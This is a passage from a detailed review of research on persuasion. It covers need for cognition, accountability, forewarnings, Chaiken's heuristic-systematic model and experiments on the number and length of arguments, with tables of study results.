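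Neither the exam nor the razor experiment could test whether careful readers ended up closer to the truth. The strong arguments only had to appeal to a pretest group, and the razor didn't exist. Students who expected to choose a razor were persuaded by its close shaves in a comparison test that nobody had carried out. Students who paid less attention to the claims were less affected by them.

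## Need for cognition, accountability and forewarning (1977–1992)

In the exam and razor experiments, students paid more attention to the arguments when the outcome would affect them. People with little at stake may also think about a message because they enjoy thinking, expect to defend their opinion, or know that a speaker is about to try to change it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo class need for cognition and forewarning as motivational variables, and say that such variables can affect the direction of a person's thinking as well as its intensity. For example, a reader who wants to find fault may study a text closely and still judge it unfairly.

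### People who enjoy thinking

In 1982 Cacioppo and Petty published a 34-statement questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which UBC Sauder's *Need for Cognition (NFC)* describes as the "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive endeavors". Two years later they and Chuan Feng Kao published a version with 18 statements. In the format Wabash College describes, people rate each statement on a nine-point scale from +4 (very strong agreement) to −4 (very strong disagreement). Agreeing with "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours" raises the score. Agreeing with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" lowers it, so an answer of −4 to that statement adds four points. Totals on the 18-statement version can run from −72 to +72. The statements concern enjoyment of thinking rather than skill at it, so a slow reader who loves puzzles could score higher than a quick reader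 who finds them tedious.

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris used the questionnaire in a persuasion study in which students with high or low scores read either strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, students high in need for cognition were more favourable to the exam after strong arguments than after weak ones, while those low in it were less sensitive to the difference. Petty and Cacioppo had earlier found the same kind of interaction with personal relevance. However, FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records a 2016 replication with 2,365 participants in which argument quality mattered but its interaction with need for cognition was not reliable.

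Even taken at face value, the 1983 result is weaker evidence about causes than the relevance experiments, because the researchers could randomly assign messages but not need for cognition. Students who enjoy thinking may also have larger vocabularies, better schooling or more knowledge of how universities work, any of which would help them spot a poor argument without extra effort. Researchers can measure and adjust for the differences they think of, but random assignment tends to even out the others too.

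Motivation may be a large part of the explanation. According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, low scorers can think as much and as well as high scorers when a situation strongly calls for it, and high scorers may make little effort when it doesn't. If low scorers lacked the ability, a demanding situation would not help them much. The trait seems to describe how much people think when nothing pushes them to think more.

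### Expecting to justify an opinion

Having to explain oneself to others is one such push, and experimenters can assign it at random. Philip Tetlock published two influential experiments on accountability in 1983. In the first, some people expected to justify their political opinions to someone whose liberal or conservative views they knew. Psych Safety's *Accountability* reports that they moved their stated positions towards that person's but did not think in more complex ways. Others, who expected to answer to someone whose views they did not know, kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently anticipating objections.

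Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, repeated this comparison with 325 participants and also varied whether people had already committed themselves. The issues were affirmative action, capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition fees at the University of California. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others afterwards. The experimenters promised everyone that the written thoughts would stay confidential, but told accountable participants that a discussion partner would see their ratings.

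Two coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing the innocent scored 3, and higher scores required relating such considerations to each other. The table shows the average scores, along with participants' attitudes on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal).

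| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among participants who had not yet taken a stand, those facing an unknown audience thought in the most complex way. Their average complexity score was 2.05, well below the 3 given to someone who sees two sides without connecting them. Once people had rated the policies, accountability instead made their thoughts simpler and more one-sided. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, because these participants were collecting reasons why they had been right. Participants who committed themselves without expecting to answer to anyone did not simplify their thinking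 in this way.

Participants who knew their partner's views moved towards them only if they had first spent time writing down their thoughts. Tetlock and colleagues had instead expected conformity to be a quick habit that saves people the trouble of thinking. When they adjusted statistically for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the shift shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their partner would and had partly persuaded themselves. On that reading, the partner's opinion served as a peripheral cue and also influenced which considerations came to mind.

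All the accountable participants in this experiment knew about the coming discussion before they gave an opinion. In his other 1983 experiment, Tetlock varied when participants learned that they would have to justify their judgments. They read the evidence in a murder trial and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People usually give too much weight to the evidence they see first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict were more willing to revise their first impression, but those who learned this only after reading the evidence were not. By then they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence, and they could change only how they defended their conclusion.

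Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, could check people's judgments against correct answers, which the exam and razor studies lacked. They showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict those people's answers to other items. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and were less overconfident. Tetlock and colleagues point out that raising a task's importance has been found to worsen overconfidence, so accountability does more than make a judgment matter to people.

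None of these studies compared strong and weak versions of a persuasive message. In 1980, Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams asked students to evaluate an editorial, telling some that they were its only evaluator and others that they shared the job with nine other people. Argument quality made more difference to the students who believed they were solely responsible. Nobody asked them to justify their opinions, however, so the claim that accountability makes people more sensitive to argument quality depends on combining the two lines of research.

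Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and described when it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought. Before forming an opinion, people need to learn that they will have to explain it. They should not know the audience's views, but they should believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is more interested in how they reached their judgment than in what it is, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience thinks tend to conform, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Many ordinary kinds of supervision fail to meet these conditions. For instance, an employee whose manager has already announced a preference can satisfy the manager more easily by agreeing than by thinking the matter through.

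More thought doesn't always improve a judgment even when those conditions hold. Lerner and Tetlock argue that accountability mainly corrects errors that come from carelessness. It doesn't help when people have never learned the statistical rule they need, and it can make some errors worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. Suppose that a student's hours of study help to predict her grades but her taste in sport doesn't. Adding a remark about tennis tends to dilute the useful fact, making people's predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among accountable participants. They may have assumed that they should be able to explain how they had used everything they were given.

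### Warnings of a persuasive message

A warning that a persuasive message is coming could make people read it more carefully, whether to weigh the arguments impartially, to look for objections, or to look for reasons to agree. The following table shows how each kind of reading should change agreement compared with casual reading.

| What the warned person does | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
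|---|---|---|
| Weighs them impartially | More agreement | Less agreement |
| Looks for objections | Less agreement | Less agreement |
| Looks for reasons to agree | More agreement | More agreement |

Strong arguments for an unwelcome proposal are therefore the clearest test of whether a warning leads people to scrutinize the message impartially or to search for objections. Weak arguments can't distinguish the two, because agreement falls in both cases.

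Researchers distinguish two kinds of warning. One gives the topic and position of the message, for example that the speaker will argue for higher tuition fees. The other reveals that the speaker intends to persuade and may leave out the topic. People who know the topic and position can begin to argue back before the message starts, but those who know only that a persuasive message is coming have nothing specific to argue against.

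Petty and Cacioppo found in 1977 that a speech for a policy students disliked persuaded them less if they were warned of its topic and position a few minutes beforehand. Students who had no warning but spent those minutes writing down their thoughts on the topic also resisted the speech. The warning seems to matter less than the thinking it prompts. This thinking is almost bound to be one-sided, because people can't weigh arguments they haven't heard and must rely on what they already believe, which for an unwelcome proposal is mostly objections.

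If that explanation is right, such a warning should need some time to work. In 1975 Glen Hass and Kathleen Grady found that a warning of topic and position produced resistance only with a delay before the message, while a warning of persuasive intent worked without one. William Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 forewarning studies found no effect of delay. But 12 studies may be too few to detect such a difference, particularly if only one kind of warning depends on delay.

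In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo tested how warnings of persuasive intent affect persuasion. Students heard a recording of strong arguments for comprehensive exams. Some first learned that it was designed to change their minds, while others heard that it came from a journalism class. The warning made little difference when the proposal did not affect the students. When it concerned their own university, the warning made the recording less persuasive and led them to list more counterarguments. Relevance normally makes strong arguments more persuasive, and if the warning had simply increased students' impartial scrutiny, agreement should have risen.

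The students may also have had a simpler reason to resist. Jack Brehm's reactance theory holds that people who feel their freedom to hold an opinion is threatened will reassert that freedom, which they can do by rejecting the message without considering what it says. In a 1986 study by Fukada, people who knew of a speaker's persuasive intent worried more than others about having their opinions manipulated. Wood and Quinn (2003) acknowledge in *Forewarned and Forearmed* that reactance could also explain the effect of relevance in the 1979 experiment, if people feel such threats most strongly on issues that matter to them. The extra counterarguments favour biased thinking as the explanation, but, as with other thought lists, the students may have produced them after deciding to reject the message.

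Benoit found an average correlation of 0.18 between having a warning and resisting the message, so warnings accounted for about 3% of the variation in attitudes. Wood and Quinn assembled a larger set of studies and separated those that measured attitudes after the message from those that measured them between the warning and the message. Warned people resisted messages once they received them. Before the message, they moved away from the position they expected to hear if the topic was involving and its consequences were immediate, but towards it if the topic was less involving.

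Wood and Quinn suspect that these people wanted to avoid looking gullible. Someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid embarrassment by agreeing beforehand. This early agreement seems shallow, since in experiments by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people returned to their original opinions once they learned that the message had been cancelled.

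## The heuristic-systematic model (1980–1994)

The experiments on relevance, accountability and warnings mostly tested what makes people examine a message. Shelly Chaiken was at least as interested in what people do when they don't examine it and how they decide they have thought enough. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, trace her approach partly to a 1975 dissertation by Shelley Taylor. Taylor showed women photographs of three men and gave some of them false readings of their bodily responses that suggested a strong preference for one man. Women who didn't expect to meet any of the men rated the men's looks in line with the readings. Those who expected to meet one of them disregarded the readings and spent longer looking at the photographs. Chaiken, then a graduate student, suspected that people treat persuasive messages in much the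 same way.

### Likeable and unlikeable speakers

Chaiken (1980) reported two tests of this idea in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. For the first, she recruited 207 students at the University of Massachusetts, who believed they were attending the first of two sessions. A rigged draw gave each student a topic to discuss at the second session. The topic was either a claim that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or a proposal that the university switch from two terms a year to three. The students then read an interview with a university administrator about either their own topic or the other one.

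The administrator called undergraduates responsible and mature in one version of the interview, and irresponsible and immature in the other. He then gave either six arguments for his position or two that Chaiken drew at random from the six. Afterwards, students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Chaiken measured opinion change as the distance from the average opinion of students who had read about the other topic. About ten days later, a caller posing as a campus pollster asked the students for their opinions again. The table shows the average change among the 183 students in her analysis.

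| Speaker and arguments | Own topic, same day | Own topic, ten days later | Other topic, same day | Other topic, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable, six | 2.79 | 3.02 | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Likeable, two | 2.20 | 2.48 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlikeable, six | 3.28 | 2.15 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| Unlikeable, two | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

When students expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed their opinions by about 1.7 points more than two did, while the likeable speaker had an advantage of only 0.6 points. When they expected to discuss something else, the likeable speaker had an advantage of 1.4 points, and six arguments had an advantage of 0.8 over two. In each case, only the larger effect was statistically significant.

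That is limited support, because it doesn't establish that expecting a discussion changed either effect. The direct tests of those two interactions gave p values of .24 and .25, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. Chaiken acknowledged this weakness in 1980, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood left it out of their later summary of the experiment.

The other measures were more encouraging. The experimenter secretly timed the students, and those who expected to discuss the topic spent significantly longer reading, though Chaiken reports only the significance test, not the times. They also recalled more arguments, an average of 2.40 against 1.98 for the other students. Both groups listed about the same number of thoughts, but students who expected the discussion wrote relatively more about the message than about the speaker (p = .06). Their favourable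 thoughts about the message also correlated more closely with their change of opinion (0.41, against 0.20 for the other students).

These results partly answer Petty and colleagues' objection that involved readers might simply have counted the arguments. Counting takes no extra reading time and gives people no reason to remember the arguments. But a student could have read every argument carefully and also been impressed that there were six.

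It is less clear which shortcut the other students used. Readers found the administrator who praised undergraduates more expert and trustworthy, as well as more likeable. Among students who didn't expect to discuss his topic, opinion change correlated with how expert they thought he was, not with how attractive they found him. Chaiken concluded that if these students had applied a simple rule, it was probably one about experts.

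The follow-up supported her prediction that opinions based on the speaker would fade faster. Among students who did not expect to discuss the topic, the change produced by the likeable speaker fell from 2.59 points to 1.65. The unlikeable speaker had barely changed this group's opinions. Among students who expected the discussion, opinion change was stable on average, but it fell from 3.28 to 2.15 for those who had read six arguments from the unlikeable speaker. Each group had only 20 to 26 students, so details like this may be due to chance.

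In the second experiment, 80 of Chaiken's own students at the University of Toronto took part after class one evening. They read a case for a three-term year that would begin in either 1981 or 1985. The case contained either five arguments from an administrator who had insulted the university and the city, or one argument from an administrator who had praised them.

| Start of the new system | Unlikeable speaker, five arguments | Likeable speaker, one argument |
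|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 3.73 | 2.78 |
| 1985 | 2.18 | 4.68 |

This time the interaction was significant, F(1,76) = 4.30. Most of it came from the students who read about 1985. They clearly preferred the likeable speaker with one argument. The 1981 group's preference for five arguments was small enough to be due to chance.

Chaiken also asked the students how far they generally agree with people they like. Ratings were highest among students who expected the change in 1981 and had read only one argument. She suggested that these students wanted to judge the proposal on its merits but had too little information, so they relied on their liking for the speaker. If so, people may rely on a cue when they lack evidence, not only when they lack interest.

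### Rules that people learn

Chaiken called careful examination of a message systematic processing. The psychologist Icek Ajzen suggested the name "heuristic" for the alternative. In this model, a heuristic is a simple rule that connects an easily noticed feature with a conclusion, such as "experts are usually right" or "if most people agree, it is probably true". In a later chapter, Chaiken listed features that can trigger these rules, including a speaker's expertise or looks, an audience's reactions, and a message's length, which people may take as a sign of its strength.

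The feature and the rule are separate things. A professor's title is a cue, but it persuades a reader only if she has learned to expect professors to be right. She might have learned this from years in which teachers and doctors mostly gave her good advice. Chaiken and her colleagues treat such rules like any other knowledge and set three conditions for using one:

- The rule must be available, meaning that the person has it stored in memory.
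- It must be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind in the situation, perhaps because she used it recently.
- She must consider it reliable enough for the judgment she has to make.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood illustrate the last condition with a voter who thinks equally well of Greenpeace and the National Basketball Association. On an environmental issue, an endorsement from Greenpeace might make her much more confident, while one from the basketball league would not. People can go through these steps without intending to, and they may not notice that a rule has influenced them.

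People seem to choose their rules of thumb more carefully when they have more at stake. In a 1998 experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues, students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported comprehensive exams, or that 80% opposed them. The figure came from a poll of either 10 or 1,000 students, with no arguments for either side. Students who expected the exam the following year still used the majority opinion as a guide, but gave more weight to the larger poll. Those who expected it in ten years followed the majority regardless of the poll's size.

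### How much thinking is enough

In 1980 Chaiken described a trade-off between saving effort and being right, and assumed that people prefer to save effort. By 1989 she, Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly had developed this into the sufficiency principle, under which people stop thinking once they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. This desired level of confidence is called the sufficiency threshold. People who are below it try heuristics first, because they are easy. If heuristics don't raise their confidence enough, they examine the message's content until they reach the threshold, as long as they have the time and ability.

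Suppose a reader is judging a new bicycle lock, and her confidence in her judgment starts at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 (all numbers here are invented). A recommendation from an independent testing magazine raises her confidence to 55, while one in a shop's own leaflet raises it only to 35. She wants to reach 50 if she is merely curious, and 80 if she is about to buy the lock.

| Reader and source (invented) | Desired confidence | Confidence after seeing the source | Remaining gap |
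|---|---|---|---|
| Curious, magazine | 50 | 55 | None |
| Curious, leaflet | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Buying, magazine | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Buying, leaflet | 80 | 35 | 45 |

The curious reader can stop once she sees the magazine's name, but the buyer has to read on. If the first argument raises the buyer's confidence to 65, the second to 74 and the third to 81, she stops after the third, even if the review contains three more. Reading can also widen the gap. If the curious reader sees at a glance that the review praises only the lock's colour, her confidence might fall from 55 to 40, giving her a reason to look more closely.

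A gap leads to effort only if the person expects the effort to help. If the rest of the review is about metallurgy, and the buyer thinks that reading it would leave her at 55, she will probably stop there, 25 points short of what she wanted. Her behavior would look the same as that of the curious reader who stopped because she was satisfied.

Bohner and colleagues (1998), in *Motivational Determinants of Systematic Processing*, tested this addition to the theory. They told students to expect information to review before making judgments, and gave them feedback that made them feel either good or bad at processing it. Students with an important task chose to see more information than students with an unimportant one, but only if they thought they were good at processing it. A larger gap between desired and actual confidence accounted statistically for this difference. In a second experiment,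 all the students had an important task and read a persuasive message. Only those who felt capable read it systematically, judging by how the strength of its arguments affected them.

The sufficiency principle is hard to test unless researchers measure the gap, because they can otherwise explain any amount of reading afterwards by supposing that the reader's threshold was high or low.

### Shortcuts and arguments in the same judgment

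A person who examines the arguments doesn't have to stop using heuristics, so the model needs an account of what happens when she does both. Chaiken and her colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **Additivity:** the cue and the arguments point the same way, and each adds something to the person's attitude.
- **Attenuation:** the arguments contradict the cue, and thinking about them weakens or cancels its effect.
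- **Bias:** the cue creates an expectation about the arguments, which tilts how the person interprets them. This is most likely when the arguments are open to more than one reading.

In 1991, Maheswaran and Chaiken tested the sufficiency principle, additivity and attenuation. They varied the importance of the task and whether the quality of a message matched what a heuristic cue had led people to expect. People with an important task examined the message thoroughly in both cases. Those with an unimportant task mostly relied on the cue when the two matched, but examined the content when they clashed. According to the sufficiency principle, the clash had lowered their confidence below even a modest threshold. Participants' attitudes also generally fitted additivity and attenuation.

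Surprise does not always have this effect. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) note that people tend to process a message less when its source takes an unexpected position, possibly because such a source seems sincere, which makes listeners more confident without further checking. Under the sufficiency principle, the effect would then depend on whether surprise lowers or raises confidence.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, tested all three outcomes in one experiment. Participants read a favourable description of a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. In the high-importance condition, they learned that they were among a few respondents, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be sold in their area. In the low-importance condition, they learned that they were part of a large group, that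 their individual opinions hardly mattered, and that the machine would be sold elsewhere. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture.

| Importance and message | What influenced attitudes to the machine |
|---|---|
| Low importance, any message | The source alone |
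| High importance, clear arguments that contradicted the source | The arguments alone (attenuation) |
| High importance, clear arguments that fitted the source | The source and the arguments, separately (additivity) |
| High importance, ambiguous arguments | The source and the arguments, with the source also tilting people's thoughts (bias) |

The last row is the most important. Participants with a strong reason to read carefully did so, yet they thought better of the same mixed description when it came from *Consumer Reports* than when it came from Kmart. Careful reading did not prevent this, because the source influenced them partly through their own thoughts about the machine. *The Role of Mood and Message Ambiguity* (1994) reports a similar result, in which a credible source biased the thoughts of readers in a sad mood when the arguments were ambiguous.

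Participants in the answering-machine experiment listed their thoughts only after rating the machine, so some may have been justifying their rating. Bias can also be reasonable. If a claim could be read as either impressive or trivial, it makes sense to trust it more when it comes from a magazine with a record of honest testing. The bias becomes a problem when the source doesn't deserve its reputation, or when a reader counts the source twice, once as a recommendation and again by reading the arguments more favourably because of it.

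### Accuracy, defence and impression

In the early version of the model, people were motivated to hold accurate opinions. Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly later added two other motives. Defence motivation is the desire to protect an existing opinion, interest or self-image, and impression motivation is the desire to hold an opinion that will please or suit other people. Either motive can lead people to use heuristics or to think carefully, but both tend to make their thinking selective, usually without their realising it.

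For example, a defensive person may follow the rule that experts know best if an expert agrees with her, but switch to the rule that outsiders can't be trusted if the expert disagrees. Someone about to meet a group whose views she doesn't know may settle on a moderate opinion because it is unlikely to cause an argument. Once she knows their views, she may go along with them, as many of Tetlock's accountable participants did.

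Serena Chen and colleagues compared the impression and accuracy motives in 1996. Students first read short scenarios meant to make them think about either getting along with people or finding the truth. They were then told that they would discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should announce election results while some polls were still open, and they learned which side the partner favoured. After reading a balanced essay on the issue, both groups listed about the same number of thoughts, but only those who had been thinking about getting along tilted their thoughts and opinions towards their partner's view.

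The sufficiency principle applies to all three motives, but people seek a different kind of confidence under each. A defensive person wants to be confident that her judgment will protect what she values. In 1997 Roger Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken gave students opinion poll results on a campus issue in which they had a vested interest. The students judged the poll more reliable when it supported that interest. When they also had arguments to read, they seemed to examine them more after an unfavourable poll, while after a favourable one they appeared to directly adopt the opinion that suited them.

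### How the model differs from the elaboration likelihood model

Both models divide persuasion into two kinds of process and give motivation and ability the same central role. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) later rejected the division into two processes. Petty and Cacioppo describe the elaboration likelihood model's two routes as a continuum, so Chaiken and Ledgerwood overstate the difference between the models when they say that it treats the routes as mutually exclusive.

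The models disagree about what happens to cues as people think harder. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence relative to the arguments. Chaiken expects the arguments to cancel the effect of a cue they contradict, but a cue that agrees with them can keep its own effect even on a highly motivated reader.

The earlier experiments give Chaiken little support on this point. In the 1981 exam experiment, students who expected the exam the next year found strong arguments about equally persuasive from either source. In Chaiken's first experiment, involved students who read six arguments were no more persuaded by the likeable administrator than by the unlikeable one. The 1994 experiment did find that the source had some additional effect, but *Consumer Reports* tests products, so its approval may be evidence about the machine. Petty and Cacioppo could therefore count that approval as an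 argument. They could also accept the result for ambiguous messages, because their fifth postulate allows a variable to bias people's thoughts.

The two models also divide their processes differently. The peripheral route includes any attitude change that doesn't come from weighing the merits, such as liking a product because of pleasant music. Heuristic processing is narrower because it requires a learned rule. Systematic processing is broader than the central route because it includes careful thought about the speaker and his reasons for speaking, which Petty and Cacioppo class as peripheral.

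Finally, Petty and Cacioppo list many things that make people think more or less, but their model has no sufficiency threshold at which a person stops thinking. With this threshold, Chaiken's model predicts more specifically that people with little at stake should stop at a reassuring cue but start reading if the content seems to contradict it. Maheswaran and Chaiken found this pattern in 1991. Petty and Cacioppo's model can accommodate the pattern by treating the contradiction as another source of motivation, but doesn't predict it as directly.

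## Number and length of arguments (1984–2024)

The flow chart in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, along with attractive and expert sources. It is an odd cue because six arguments about a tax proposal usually contain more information about it than two do, whereas a speaker's looks have no bearing on the proposal. A reader who agrees more after six arguments may have weighed each of them, or may only have noticed that there were a lot.

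Petty and colleagues raised this objection in 1981 to Chaiken's comparison of six arguments with two. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested it by varying both the number and quality of the arguments.

### Three arguments or nine

In the 1984 experiment, undergraduates read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for comprehensive exams that would begin either the next year or in ten years. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives examples of both. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One weak argument was that requiring only graduate students to take the exams was like racial discrimination.

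Using weak arguments as well as strong ones helps show whether people count arguments or read them closely. If people only count, nine arguments should persuade them more than three, regardless of the arguments' quality. If they read closely, six extra strong arguments should raise agreement, but six extra weak ones should lower it, because each gives them something else to object to. With only strong arguments, agreement should rise with the number of arguments in either case.

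The effect of adding arguments depended on how relevant the exam was to the students. Catapano (2023) reports in *15 reasons you should read this article!* that those with little at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, regardless of strength. Those with more at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three if the arguments were strong, but less persuasive if they were weak. Weaver and colleagues point out that students with little at stake even agreed more after nine weak arguments than after three strong ones.

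The high-relevance students must have responded to the arguments' content, because counting can't explain why adding weak arguments made them agree less. The low-relevance result is harder to interpret. Those students may have applied a rule that many arguments make a good case, or they may have read just closely enough to gather that the exam had nine supposed benefits, without noticing how poor some of them were. The second possibility involves some attention to content, and a total agreement score can't rule it out.

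*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) reports a similar experiment that found no such pattern. It also compared nine arguments with three, and it made the issue highly relevant to some students by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect on any measure, either overall or in combination with relevance. The arguments were of moderate quality, so careful readers had little reason to change their views much in either direction, but students with less at stake should still have found nine more persuasive. The paper suggests that any mention of a final exam question may have made all the students alert. That is possible, though the two groups did report different levels of involvement.

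The standard advice based on the 1984 result is to give strong arguments to an audience that cares and many arguments to one that doesn't. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* notes that the study behind this advice "has hardly been replicated". In June 2026 Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken began a three-year project to repeat the study four times, twice exactly and twice approximately, and combine all the replications in a meta-analysis.

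### The same three points in more words

Nine arguments take more words than three, so the 1984 experiment varied number and length together. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, separated the two by using three arguments throughout and changing only the number of words in each. They also focused on ability rather than motivation, and expected people who knew little about a subject to judge a message by its length.

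Wood and colleagues first gave psychology students in Milwaukee two minutes to list what they believed about preserving the environment, and another two to list what they had done about it. They used the total number of items to measure knowledge. Of the 120 students who completed the study, 39 had listed fewer than four items (low knowledge), 41 had listed four to six, and 40 had listed more than six (high knowledge).

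One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favour of preservation. In the strong version, he cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* and argued, for instance, that environmental rules slow economic growth and increase unemployment. In the weak version, one of his arguments was that a third world war would destroy most life on the planet, so future generations wouldn't be around to appreciate the environment. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones 83 (strong) or 71 (weak). The long ones had more detail, but pretest participants found them about as strong as the short ones.

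The students then gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable). They had averaged 2.18 at the first session, so higher numbers in the table mean that the interview persuaded them more. The figures are adjusted for each student's first opinion.

| Knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
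| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Long versions persuaded the low-knowledge students about 1.5 points more than short ones did, F(1,107) = 6.73. In the other two groups the difference was 0.2 points or less. Strong arguments persuaded the high-knowledge students about 1.1 points more than weak ones did, F(1,107) = 3.94. Persuasion was greatest among low-knowledge students who received the long, weak message, although each figure in the table comes from only 8 to 14 people.

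This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it appears. The hypothesis was that knowledge changes the effect of length, and the direct test of that interaction was not significant (p < .17). A narrower test, for a steady decline in the effect from low to high knowledge, gave p < .10. Chaiken's first experiment had the same weakness. The evidence that knowledge makes argument quality matter more is somewhat better, with p < .07 for the interaction and p < .05 for the steady trend.

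Wood and colleagues also could not assign knowledge at random. In their pretest, students who could list more about the environment also felt more involved in the issue (a correlation of 0.51), so some of the apparent effect of ability may be due to motivation. They checked whether the lists measured a general trait, such as being quick with words. How much students could list about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict how much the interview changed their opinions. This makes a general trait less likely but does not rule out motivation. The actions students listed also predicted opinion change better than the beliefs they listed, which suggests that the measure partly captured commitment to the cause.

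Another difficulty is that the low-knowledge students don't seem to have used the supposed rule that length implies strength. If they had, they should have rated the long messages as stronger, but length had no reliable effect on ratings of the arguments' validity. Actual strength had a large effect, with low-knowledge students giving the strong versions about 10.5 on a 15-point scale and the weak ones about 6.4. Like the distracted students in Albarracin and Wyer's experiment, they could tell the better arguments from the worse ones but didn't use the difference in forming an opinion. Wood and colleagues suggest that they went by surface signs such as statistics and well-known sources, which a reader can spot without being able to judge the claims themselves.

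Across all three groups, students saw the speaker as more expert when he gave the long version (p = .05). The low-knowledge students may therefore have trusted him because he said more, rather than applied a rule about long messages. The study is fair evidence that extra words can persuade people who know little about a subject, but only weak evidence that knowing more protects people from this effect.

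### When extra reasons make a case worse

More arguments often make a message more persuasive. Catapano describes a study in which people played jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. They thought the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did. The effect of adding arguments changes when the new ones are weaker than those already there.

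In a pilot study for the 1984 paper, three strong arguments were more persuasive alone than with three specious ones added. Later tests had conflicting results, so Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, separately varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments and the relevance of the issue, again using a message that proposed comprehensive exams. They found clear evidence that weak arguments reduced the attitude change produced by strong ones, and the thoughts students listed suggested that the students had combined their reactions to both.

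Really bad arguments can weaken a case by discrediting their author. Someone who hears the comparison with racial discrimination may decide that the author is a fool and then doubt what he says about the accrediting board. Weaver and colleagues tested whether reasons that are true and relevant, but minor, also weaken a case. They compared lists of ten reasons from real public campaigns with shorter versions of each list containing only the strongest reasons.

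In Weaver and colleagues' first study, 34 smokers read either the US National Institutes of Health's ten reasons to quit or only the two most serious. The full list included heart attacks and lung cancer, but also better-smelling clothes. Smokers who read two reasons were more inclined to quit than those who read all ten (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the consequences of smoking as more severe (6.39 against 4.80). When another 34 people were asked to imagine running the campaign, 88% chose the list of ten.

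The second study used a county election office's reasons for young people to vote. Students who read the best three said they were more likely to vote (6.25 on a seven-point scale) than students who read all ten (5.54). In the third study, 54 students who wanted to be fit read either three or ten reasons to exercise. Those high in need for cognition had stronger intentions to exercise after reading three reasons than after ten (an estimated 4.99 versus 3.66). Those low in it had slightly stronger intentions after ten (4.62 versus 4.21), but that difference could easily be chance. This resembles the 1984 pattern, in which adding weak arguments made a message less persuasive to careful readers and more persuasive to others. But the samples were small, and only about 5% to 7% of the students invited to the second and third studies took part.

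### Adding and averaging

Weaver and colleagues explain their results by proposing that people average the quality of the reasons for a case, so a minor favourable reason lowers their judgment of it. If people added the reasons up, a minor one would still help a little. In earlier research, Weaver, Garcia and Norbert Schwarz had found that people considered a scholarship of $1,750 more generous than one of $1,750 plus $15 for books. The $15 makes the second scholarship worth more but lowers the average value of its parts.

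The following table uses invented argument strengths, where 10 is an excellent reason for a proposal, 0 is irrelevant and negative numbers count against the proposal. The average in the last column includes the reader's initial opinion, a neutral 0, as one more item. Norman Anderson, who developed the averaging model in the 1960s, allowed for such an initial opinion.

| Strengths of the reasons (invented) | Sum | Average | Average including a starting opinion of 0 |
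|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 5, 5 | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |
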